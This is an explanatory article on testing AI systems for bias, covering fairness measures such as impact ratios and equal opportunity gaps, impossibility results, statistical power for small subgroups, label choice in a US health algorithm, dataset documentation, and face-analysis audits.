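# Testing AI systems for bias from design to deployment

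## What is bias in an AI system, and how is it measured?

Bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how the system treats groups of people that puts one of them at a disadvantage. For example, a hiring tool may recommend men more often than equally qualified women, or a program that reads chest X-rays may miss more disease in one ethnic group than in another. A system can be biased even if its programmers are not prejudiced. Similarly, US employment law recognises adverse impact, which is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. Personal characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex and age, are called protected attributes. People who share one or more of them, such as women over 80, form a subgroup.

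Bias in AI drew wide public attention in 2016, when the US news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) recounts the dispute that followed. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk score meant the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both were right, but they were measuring different things, and no adjustment to the scores could have satisfied both.

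### How a model learns, and the stages it goes through

Most AI systems are models, which are mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a probability of repayment. Developers build a model from past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Each example has a set of recorded facts (the features) and a correct answer (the label). Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs come close to the labels. A language model is first trained in much the same way, except that the label is the next word of a text.

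Training usually minimises the average error over all the examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size. If one applicant in twenty is over 70, mistakes about the over-70s make up a small part of the total, and a model can score well overall while doing badly on that group. Deleting age from the data does not necessarily remove the bias, because other features may serve as proxies, which reveal a protected attribute indirectly, as a postcode can reveal race. Ferrara calls this approach naive for that reason in a doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

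The life cycle of a system runs from choosing the task through collecting data, training, testing and release to live use. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow an imaginary loan-approval system through these stages. The lender first decides what to predict, perhaps whether a borrower will repay. It then decides whether to collect records on everyone in the state, people with credit cards, or past loan applicants. With 1,000 records, the team might train on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of the model, and hold back 300 for a final test. The finished model produces a score between 0 and 1, so someone must also pick the cut-off above which it recommends a loan.

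After release, a loan officer sees the recommendation and may choose not to follow it. The people who now apply may differ from those in the 1,000 records, a mismatch called distribution shift. The bank's decisions also affect the data it collects later. An applicant the bank turns down never gets the chance to repay, so the next round of data holds no evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

### Seven places where harm gets in

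Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of bias across a model's life cycle. They find the usual explanation for why a model treats groups differently, "the data is biased," too vague to act on.

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data is accurate, but the world it records is unequal | Software that learns word meanings from news text links "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
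| Representation bias | The data holds too few examples of some people | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 2.1% from India, and models trained on it did worse on Indian bridegrooms |
| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for the thing that matters, or a worse one for some groups | Arrests stand in for crime, though police watch some neighbourhoods more closely |
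| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for whom the same input means different things | A general-purpose tool reads a local rapper's lyrics, in the posts of Chicago teenagers, as threats |
| Learning bias | A choice made in training widens the gaps | Shrinking a model to save memory costs the most accuracy on rare kinds of example |
| Evaluation bias | The test data does not resemble the people the system will meet | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common sets of test faces, so high error rates on them barely moved the score |
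| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its purpose | Judges use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

The sources of bias overlap, and one system can have several. It is important to tell them apart because a remedy for one does nothing for another, as Suresh and Guttag show with a hypothetical example of two colleagues at a hospital. A researcher builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. Her co-worker has a model that rates job applicants from their CVs, and it gives women lower ratings. He also adds more data on women, but nothing changes. His labels were ratings that people had given to earlier candidates, and if those ratings undervalued women, the added data contained the same bias. A US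 health algorithm had the same kind of fault because it predicted patients' costs instead of their illness.

The harm that bias causes also varies. One possible harm is an unequal decision, where the system recommends fewer people from one group for a job, a loan or a course of treatment. Another is unequal accuracy. In 2018, for example, commercial face-analysis programs made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other people. (Developers have since tested such programs on more balanced sets of faces.) A tool could select men and women at the same rate and still be less accurate for women, for instance by picking the best 30% of men and a random 30% of women. A third harm is demeaning portrayal, such as a chatbot repeating a stereotype. Researchers call this representational harm, in contrast to the allocative harm of withholding a loan or a job. The chatbot hasn't denied anyone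 anything, and there may be no correct answer against which to count its errors. The calculations below cover only decisions and accuracy.

### The measures

The simplest measure of bias, the impact ratio, requires only a record of each person's group and outcome. A group's selection rate is the share of its members that the system selects or recommends, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If a tool passes 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.42 / 0.60, or 0.7.

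Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. The rule comes from guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. For example, if an employer hires three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1.

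The four-fifths rule is now losing its official standing. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind these selection standards, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) describes the measure as a final rule. Employers remain liable for adverse impact under Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination, so they still have a reason to calculate the ratio. The 0.8 threshold is also a convention well beyond the federal agencies. *Demographic Benchmarking* (Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez, 2025), written by staff at the audit firm Eticas AI, counts ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 as fair. New York City's audit law for hiring tools requires employers to publish impact ratios.

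Some analysts subtract the two selection rates instead of dividing them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues accept a difference of up to 10 percentage points either way. The choice of method matters most when a system selects a small share of people. For example, selection rates of 10% and 5% pass the difference test because they are only 5 points apart, but they fail the ratio test badly because their ratio is 0.5.

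The measures above do not account for who was qualified to be selected. With labels that record this, an analyst can sort people into four groups: true positives (qualified and selected), false negatives (qualified but not selected), false positives (unqualified but selected) and true negatives (unqualified and not selected). The analyst can then calculate three rates from the number of people in each group.

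- The true positive rate is the share of people who qualify, or have the disease, whom the system correctly identifies: true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who do not qualify whom the system selects all the same: false positives divided by false positives plus true negatives.
- Predictive value starts from the other end. It is the share of selected people who really do qualify: true positives divided by true positives plus false positives.

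The equal opportunity gap is the difference between two groups' true positive rates. A gap of zero means that a qualified person has the same chance of selection in either group. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also allow 10 percentage points either way for this measure. In a cancer screening programme, that limit would allow ten more missed cancers in one group than in the other for every hundred people with cancer. These limits are conventions, and a gap that is acceptable in film recommendations may be too large in medicine.

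### One tool, three verdicts

Suppose a tool screens job applicants from two groups of 1,000. In group A, 500 applicants are qualified, and in group B, 200 are. In both groups, the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and wrongly selects 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who qualify | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified people selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified people selected | 50 | 80 |
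| All people selected | 450 | 240 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Predictive value | 89% | 67% |

The equal opportunity gap is zero, so the tool shows no bias on that measure. The impact ratio is 24 / 45, or 0.53, far below four-fifths. Among the people selected, one in nine from group A is unqualified, compared with one in three from group B. A manager who interviews them may well start to discount the tool's recommendations for group B, including the 160 people who are qualified.

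The tool's error rates are the same in both columns. All the difference comes from the base rate, which is the share of each group that qualifies: 50% in A and 20% in B. With fewer qualified people to find and more unqualified people to let through by mistake, the same error rates produce a worse mix. Chouldechova puts the relation in one equation, where p is the base rate:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − predictive value) / predictive value × true positive rate

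For group A this gives 1 × 0.125 × 0.8, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8. Both equal 10%. If p differs between two groups but predictive value does not, the false positive rate and the true positive rate cannot both be equal across the groups.

Suppose the developer raises group B's predictive value to 89% while the tool still selects 80% of the qualified people in that group. By the equation, the false positive rate in B must fall to 2.5%, a quarter of the rate in A. The tool now selects 180 people from group B instead of 240, and the impact ratio drops from 0.53 to 0.40.

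If the developer instead aims for the four-fifths rule and leaves group A's selections unchanged, the tool must select 360 people from group B, where only 200 qualify. At least 160 of those selected will be unqualified, so the false positive rate in B is at least 20% and the predictive value at most 56%. More accuracy would not help here either, because a perfect tool would select 500 people from A and 200 from B, for an impact ratio of 0.40, which is lower than the imperfect tool's.

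COMPAS is an example of this. In the Florida data that ProPublica released, covering 6,150 Black and white defendants, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, if predictive value and the true positive rate are equal for both groups, the equation gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. Northpointe's definition of fairness, equal predictive value, therefore largely guaranteed ProPublica's finding that Black defendants had a higher false positive rate.

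Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give each person a probability rather than a yes or no. Such a system can meet three conditions at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. The first condition is calibration, which means, for example, that about 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 30% should turn out positive (that is, reoffend, or have the disease). The other two are balance conditions, which require that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and that people who turn out negative do too.

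Calibration requires the average score in a group to equal that group's base rate, p. The average score is also a weighted average of y, the average score among positives, and x, the average score among negatives. So p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximately meeting all three conditions requires approximately equal base rates or near-perfect prediction, so relaxing the conditions slightly does not remove the conflict.

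These proofs show that no system can pass every reasonable fairness test when base rates differ, so somebody has to decide which errors matter most in a given use. They don't show that fairness is impossible, though people sometimes cite them that way. A developer can still close the equal opportunity gap. The repaired tool above had equal true positive rates and equal predictive value, but unequal false positive rates. The conflict between tests also shrinks as base rates converge.

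Chouldechova shows why that decision matters. If a high-risk score adds 12 months to a sentence, and the false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, then Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve an average of 2.4 months more than white defendants who also would not have. If a high-risk score instead brought extra help, as some US courts intend with a different instrument, the same 20-point gap would affect defendants differently.

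The base rate itself may be wrong, because it comes from labels, which suffer from measurement bias. The 51% and 39% are rates of recorded reoffending, and police do not record offences evenly. In the job applicant example, if 300 people in group B really qualify but past managers failed to recognise 100 of them, the records show only 200. The tool selects those 100 at the same 10% rate as other applicants recorded as unqualified, so it finds 170 of the 300 qualified people. Its true positive rate in group B is therefore 57%, although the measured rate is 80%. Selection rates avoid this error because they do not depend on labels, which is a fair argument for looking at them even where nobody expects them to be equal.

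Averages can also hide bias. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The two effects cancel, so the groups' selection rates match, but the model still applies different rules to people depending on their group.

### Why small groups defeat the test

A real test uses a sample, so the rate it measures will differ by chance from the system's actual rate. Suppose a test set contains 40 women over 80 who have a disease, and the system detects it in 32 of them. The true positive rate in this sample is 80%. The standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 40, or 6.3 points, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 12 points. The system's actual rate for such women could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%.

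Comparing two groups is harder, since both rates are uncertain. Statisticians describe a test by its power, meaning the chance that it detects a gap that really exists, and 80% is the customary target. To have 80% power to tell a true positive rate of 80% from one of 75%, the number of positive cases each group needs is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05²

which is about 1,090. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the 0.84 sets the power. Only positive cases count, because people without the disease do not enter a true positive rate. If 5% of a group has the disease, 1,090 positive cases means testing nearly 22,000 people, from that group alone.

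Real test sets are much smaller than this. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing models that predict patients' risks, instead reports the smallest gap that each comparison could reliably detect. With 40 positive cases in each group and rates around 80%, that gap is roughly 25 points. The test patients in *KAISEN* fell into 78 subgroups, with a median size of 308 patients. The smallest subgroup, Black patients without insurance, had 30. In simulations, a comparison with 500 patients per group had a 9% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. With 8,000 per group, more than any of the subgroups had, the chance was 73%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found a similar problem when testing whether two types of model differ in how well they separate patients with and without an outcome. Only 57 of 156 subgroups had enough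 cases for an adequate test.

Subgroups shrink quickly because each added characteristic multiplies the number of combinations. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and six age bands make 60 combinations, which leaves an average of five people in each in the imaginary lender's test set of 300. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) added a gap of 15 points to simulated data and ran a statistical test for it many times. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs with five people in the subgroup, and in about 95% with 120 people.

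Some groups are so small that no result, however extreme, would count as more than chance. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated where this "no-power" zone lies for selection rates. If a system refuses half of all people, it must refuse nine in a group of ten before the test detects a difference. If it refuses 90%, as a hiring tool for a popular job might, a group needs at least 35 members for the test to detect a difference, even when all of them are refused.

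A fixed cut-off such as 0.8 does not account for any of this. It produces false alarms in small groups, where one hire changes the ratio a lot. In large groups it can miss gaps that chance cannot explain. If a system selects 50% of 100,000 men and 45% of 100,000 women, the ratio of 0.9 passes, even though 5,000 fewer women than men were selected. Ferrara and colleagues propose replacing the cut-off with a test that adapts to the size of the group. When every count (selected and refused, inside the group and outside it) is at least 30, they use the standard formula for a margin of error. If any count is lower, they use a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates, updates it with the observed counts and produces a range of plausible gaps. Either way, they report a violation only if the range excludes zero.

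Significance testing reduces the false alarms more than it reduces the misses. But if an auditor tests 60 subgroups separately, with a 5% risk of error in each test, the tests will produce about three false alarms even if the system has no gaps. A large enough sample also makes trivial differences statistically significant, which is presumably why the federal guidelines include practical significance too.

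Small groups remain hard to test for bias whichever method the auditor picks. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends publishing the raw gap, its margin of error, the size of the group and the smallest gap the test could have found, and treating a group with too little data as unresolved. The auditor can then collect more data or merge the group with a larger one, but merging women over 80 with all women over 60, for example, may hide the difference the auditor was looking for. A third option is to protect the group with a policy that does not require statistical proof.

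## What can be checked before a model is trained?

Before training, a team has a plan and some data but no model outputs to measure. It can still check what the system will predict, whether the label measures that equally well for every group, who is missing from the data, and which features act as proxies for group membership. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, point out that most remedies for bias come much later, after harm has appeared and the organisation has committed resources to a design.

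### Choosing what to predict

A goal such as "find the patients who need the most help" is too vague for a model to learn. The team has to replace it with something recorded for every past case, which becomes the label. Nobody records need itself, so a hospital might use the cost of a patient's care, the number of emergency visits or the number of chronic illnesses. Each of these is a stand-in for need, so it may have measurement bias.

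*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this fault in a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type scored about 200 million people a year. The program predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims data, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. A score in the top 3% put a patient forward for extra care automatically, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

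The researchers obtained the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared patients who had the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

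The program was nevertheless good at predicting costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 over the next year and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people can find it harder to travel to a clinic or get away from work, and Black patients may trust doctors less or get different treatment from them. An accurate prediction of cost therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were.

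A developer could have found the $1,801 gap before training anything. The comparison needs only the proposed label, a more direct measure of need, and each patient's race. The measure of need may also have faults. For example, people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, so a count of diagnosed illnesses may understate how ill they are. Obermeyer and colleagues used blood tests and blood-pressure readings as a further check.

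### What a better label changes

Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the program selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the bias by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

That figure shows how large the bias was, but a new label alone would not necessarily produce that result. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which cannot be known in advance, and it never replaced a white patient with a sicker white patient. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and tested them on patients whose data they had held out of training. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

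| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all patients' active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, but the selected patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. Even a hospital that only wants to save money has a reason to avoid the total-cost label, because these care programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies. Predicting avoidable cost is closer to that purpose, and it raised the share of Black patients by about half.

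Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

The manufacturer confirmed the result by repeating the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients, in which Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then replaced the label with a mix of predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same data, features and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

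### Which later tests would have missed the fault?

Accuracy tests would have missed the problem because they compare predictions with the label, which the program predicted well. Checking that a given score corresponded to the same cost for both races would have missed it for the same reason, as would monitoring after launch if it compared predicted costs with actual ones. An equal opportunity gap calculated from cost records would have shown whether the program identified high-cost patients of both races equally often, but not whether it identified sick patients equally often.

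The impact ratio would have suggested bias against the wrong group. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of the patients selected, so the program selected them at a higher rate than white patients. The impact ratio for white patients is 0.63, which suggests adverse impact against them under the four-fifths rule. But the ratio does not account for illness, and Black patients in the sample had an average of 1.9 chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for white patients. A matched-pair test that changed only the patient's race would also have missed the bias, because race was not an input.

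### Who is missing from the data?

A team can find representation gaps by comparing the people in its data with the people the system will serve. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, advise naming the groups at risk in advance, with help from published research, specialists and people with experience of the condition or service. The team can then count each group, including combinations such as women over 80. It can also use the sample-size formula in the previous section to check whether a later test will have enough cases to detect a gap.

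How to fix a gap in the data depends on what caused it. Records from large city hospitals leave out people in remote areas, and collecting more records from the same hospitals will not add them. People with limited mobility may be missing from clinical trial data because they could not attend the screening appointment. Sometimes the team itself removed people from the records, for instance by deleting patients who did not fit the categories male and female. Merging several small ethnic groups into "other" keeps their records but removes the information about which group each person belongs to.

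A group can also be well represented in a dataset and still have worse data. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger, can overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, and a model trained on those readings would learn the error. Patients who cannot afford to travel to appointments may have more missing test results, so a team should compare the share of missing values between groups before filling them in.

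### Why deleting the protected attribute does not work

Deleting race or sex from the data, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, leaves any proxies in place, and their effect can be large. Suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of a city, and the rest of each group lives in the south. A hiring model trained without group data recommends 70% of northern applicants and 40% of southern ones. It therefore recommends 64% of group A and 46% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.72.

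A team can look for proxies by training a simple model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features. If the model does much better than guessing, those features together reveal the attribute, even if no single one does. Deleting them all may leave little to learn from. Kusner and Loftus give the example of parole in a 2020 article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A court might remove ethnic origin and keep the number of previous offences, but that number reflects any bias in policing, so the court must either keep biased data or discard nearly everything.

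Kusner and Loftus suggest drawing a causal model, a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences. In their example of work visas, an applicant's country influences their religion, and country, religion and type of work all influence the visa decision. An algorithm that used only type of work would give the same answer if the applicant's religion had been different. However, the diagram depends on assumptions, because the same records could come from a world in which religion has no effect on visas. The team needs experiments or expert knowledge to choose between the two explanations.

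Deleting the attribute also makes bias harder to measure. Without it, as Alderman and colleagues explain, nobody can see which groups the data underrepresents or compare the system's performance between them. The health program ignored race, and researchers could expose its bias only because the hospital's records included race. A team can keep the attribute out of the model's inputs but store it separately for testing. A team without this data must estimate which group each person belongs to, which introduces errors.

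Keeping the data can put people in danger. In some countries, a leaked record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing only group totals in such cases. Totals show how many people from each group are in the dataset, but testers can't use them to calculate a model's error rate for each group.

### Writing down what the data can and cannot support

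The people who train a model often did not collect its data, so they depend on what the collectors wrote down. The best-known format for these records is the datasheet, which has 56 questions, including who funded the dataset and how its creators share it. A version for health data, the Healthsheet, has 83, adding questions about which countries the data came from and the rules for who could take part.

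The STANDING Together recommendations (Alderman et al.) cover what the documentation for a health dataset should contain. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 concern documentation. Under these, a dataset's creators should list the groups in the data and those known to be missing, and explain why they are missing. They should state whether people reported their own attributes and how many people appear as "unknown" or "other". They should also describe who chose the labels, how the labels were produced and which ones carry a high risk of bias, such as healthcare cost used as a measure of need.

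The standard formats do not cover all of this. In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) split the recommendations into 51 items and checked five formats for them. The Healthsheet covered 29, and the other alternatives to the datasheet covered fewer. Thirteen items were in none of the formats, including a description of any bias that labelling might introduce. A hospital could complete all five documents, then, without having to explain why cost was a poor label.

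Few datasets have any such document. Heinke and colleagues searched published papers and the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024 and found 260 documents in these formats, 18 of them for health datasets. Of 1,332 papers they analysed that cited the original datasheet proposal, only 64 contained or mentioned a datasheet. Companies may have other documents that they do not publish. These documents are probably rare partly because they are slow to prepare. When some of the same researchers prepared a Healthsheet for a diabetes dataset, it took more than 15 people over two months.

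### How often do teams do this early work?

No study here gives a rate, but several show where teams and researchers focus. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. The interviewees knew that fairness problems often start early, with unbalanced data, poor labels and gaps in coverage. Some teams balanced or cleaned their data, but inconsistently, and they often did not document what fairness required of the system. Teams often put accuracy, deadlines and missing features ahead of fairness. Interviews with 26 people can reveal these pressures but can't show how common they are.

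In *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, the same research group (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) collected 686 extracts from 65 blog posts, reports and technical articles that practitioners read. Among the extracts about managing fairness, 55 concerned model training and ways to reduce bias in it, 31 concerned monitoring and evaluation, and 30 concerned collecting and preparing data. Only 14 concerned requirements and policy, the category closest to deciding what a system should do. Nguyen and colleagues call current efforts "primarily reactive". That description fits the lack of attention to requirements, but it fits data work less well, since data got about as much attention as monitoring. The counts measure what people write about, which may differ from what they do.

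Academic research has a similar imbalance. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) classified 95 studies and found that they focused more on adjusting a model's outputs after training than on early stages or the causes of bias. Few of the studies involved companies.

### When the goal itself is unjust

A team can pass every check on its data and labels and still build an unjust system. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it starts after an institution has chosen the objective. For example, a fairness test would find no gap between groups in a welfare system that wrongly accuses people of fraud at the same high rate in every group. They call the risk "bias laundering", because a political choice about what to predict reaches the public with the authority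 of an audit.

Existing frameworks already cover the goal of an AI system. The risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for organisations to document a system's purpose, consult outsiders and decide whether to go ahead at all. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment includes the question of whether using AI is justified. Ragnedda and Ruiu accept this, and they want to build on such reviews instead of creating a new regulator. They object that some of the frameworks are voluntary, others cover only certain organisations, and it is often unclear who has the authority to challenge a system's purpose. They propose that every important audit should record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation. They also want people affected by the system to have a say in its objectives before launch.

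The health program supports part of their argument, since asking about alternatives to cost as the label could have exposed the fault. But it was a relatively easy case, because the program aimed both to help sick patients and to save money, and a different label served the first aim much better without abandoning the second. Changing the label would not settle a dispute over whether a welfare agency should score claimants for fraud at all.

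*ECHO* offers one way to raise such disputes early. Tantalaki and colleagues write short scenarios in which a planned system shows a particular bias, then ask members of the public and a language model what harm it would cause each group involved. They have tried this on medical diagnosis and hiring. The answers are predictions, so they can guide a design but cannot establish that a harm will occur.

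Sometimes the right decision is not to build the system. Kusner and Loftus argue that a more accurate model for predicting crime would leave many of the ethical problems of policing unsolved. They give two warning signs. One is that ethnic origin or another group characteristic influences almost every factor in the causal diagram. The other is that earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response.

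## Does more diverse training data make a model fairer?

When a team finds that its data leaves out a group, the obvious remedy is to collect more records from that group. This can work well, but only for errors caused by having too few examples. The most frequently cited case is face analysis.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women, so the researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. Dark-skinned women made up 21% of the new set. In spring 2017, all three programs did worst on these women, getting between 21% and 35% of them wrong. None got more than 0.8% of light-skinned men wrong.

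Differences in the photographs do not fully explain the gap. The South African portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and included both light- and dark-skinned people. On these portraits, Microsoft's program misclassified 24% of the dark-skinned women and made no other errors.

The companies saw the results in December 2017, before publication. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

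| Company | Error on dark-skinned women, 2017 | Error on dark-skinned women, 2018 | Gap to light-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 31.4 points |

Accuracy on light-skinned men did not decline, and the first three companies' overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. IBM reported a much lower error rate for dark-skinned women, 3.5%, but it counted only photographs that its program classified with at least 99% confidence.

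Microsoft said in 2018 that it had expanded its training and test data, started collecting more, and improved the classifier. Because it made these changes together, the results don't show how much of its improvement came from better data. IBM also stressed data, but outsiders don't know exactly what any of the companies changed. The follow-up does show that photographing dark skin does not make these errors unavoidable. It is weaker evidence that public criticism caused the improvement, because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so there is no record of how fast an unnamed company improved.

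Collecting more diverse data can also harm the people it is meant to help. IBM built a more varied set of faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, but the people pictured had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

### Face recognition since then

Recognising a person is a different task from guessing their sex. A recognition system gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 algorithms. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than 3.

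Algorithms developed in Asia showed no dramatic gap between Asian and white faces, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics*. This suggests that training data matters, because those developers probably trained on more Asian faces, though they may have differed from the others in other ways too.

Some current algorithms still have large gaps in error rates between demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) covers searches that compare one photograph with a gallery of about 350,000 people. It gives examples in which the false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so a large gap is not inevitable.

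Those ratios depend partly on the size of each group in the gallery, because a larger group offers more chances of a false match. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches almost always fall within a group and rise in proportion to its size, adjusting for size would cut the factor of 200 to about 60 and raise the factor of 19 to about 50. On this rough estimate, the algorithms were about as bad at telling West African women apart as they were at telling East Asian women apart, although the published ratios differ tenfold.

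More training data would address only some of these errors. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives depend heavily on picture quality, so a camera that underexposes dark skin can cause a gap by itself. False positives differ between groups even in good pictures, and too few training images of a group is one possible reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* also treats unbalanced data as one of several causes, and concludes that large gains in accuracy have not removed the group differences. Developers often take millions of pictures from the web without knowing who is in them, which makes the data hard to balance. By March 2026, false matches had contributed to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US, mostly of Black people, though poor police work also played a part.

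In the related task of estimating a person's age, group differences are shrinking among the newest programs, as Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026.

### Three parts of a group's error

To predict whether more data will help, a team needs to know why a model makes more errors on one group. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into three parts. The parts are defined using a hypothetical in which a team trains the same type of model many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size, and lets the resulting models vote on each person.

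- Variance is the error that arises because individual models depart from the majority vote. It is usually larger when the sample is small, since a few unusual people can then change what the model learns.
- Bias, which has a narrower statistical meaning here, is the error that arises because the majority vote itself differs from the best possible prediction. For example, a model that can only draw straight lines may fit one group well and another badly.
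- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because the recorded features do not fully determine the outcome.

The three parts add up to the group's error, so the gap between groups A and B is

(noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B)

More records reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces statistical bias, and new features reduce noise. If noise differs between the groups, a model using the existing features can be expected to close the gap only by making worse predictions than it could for at least one group.

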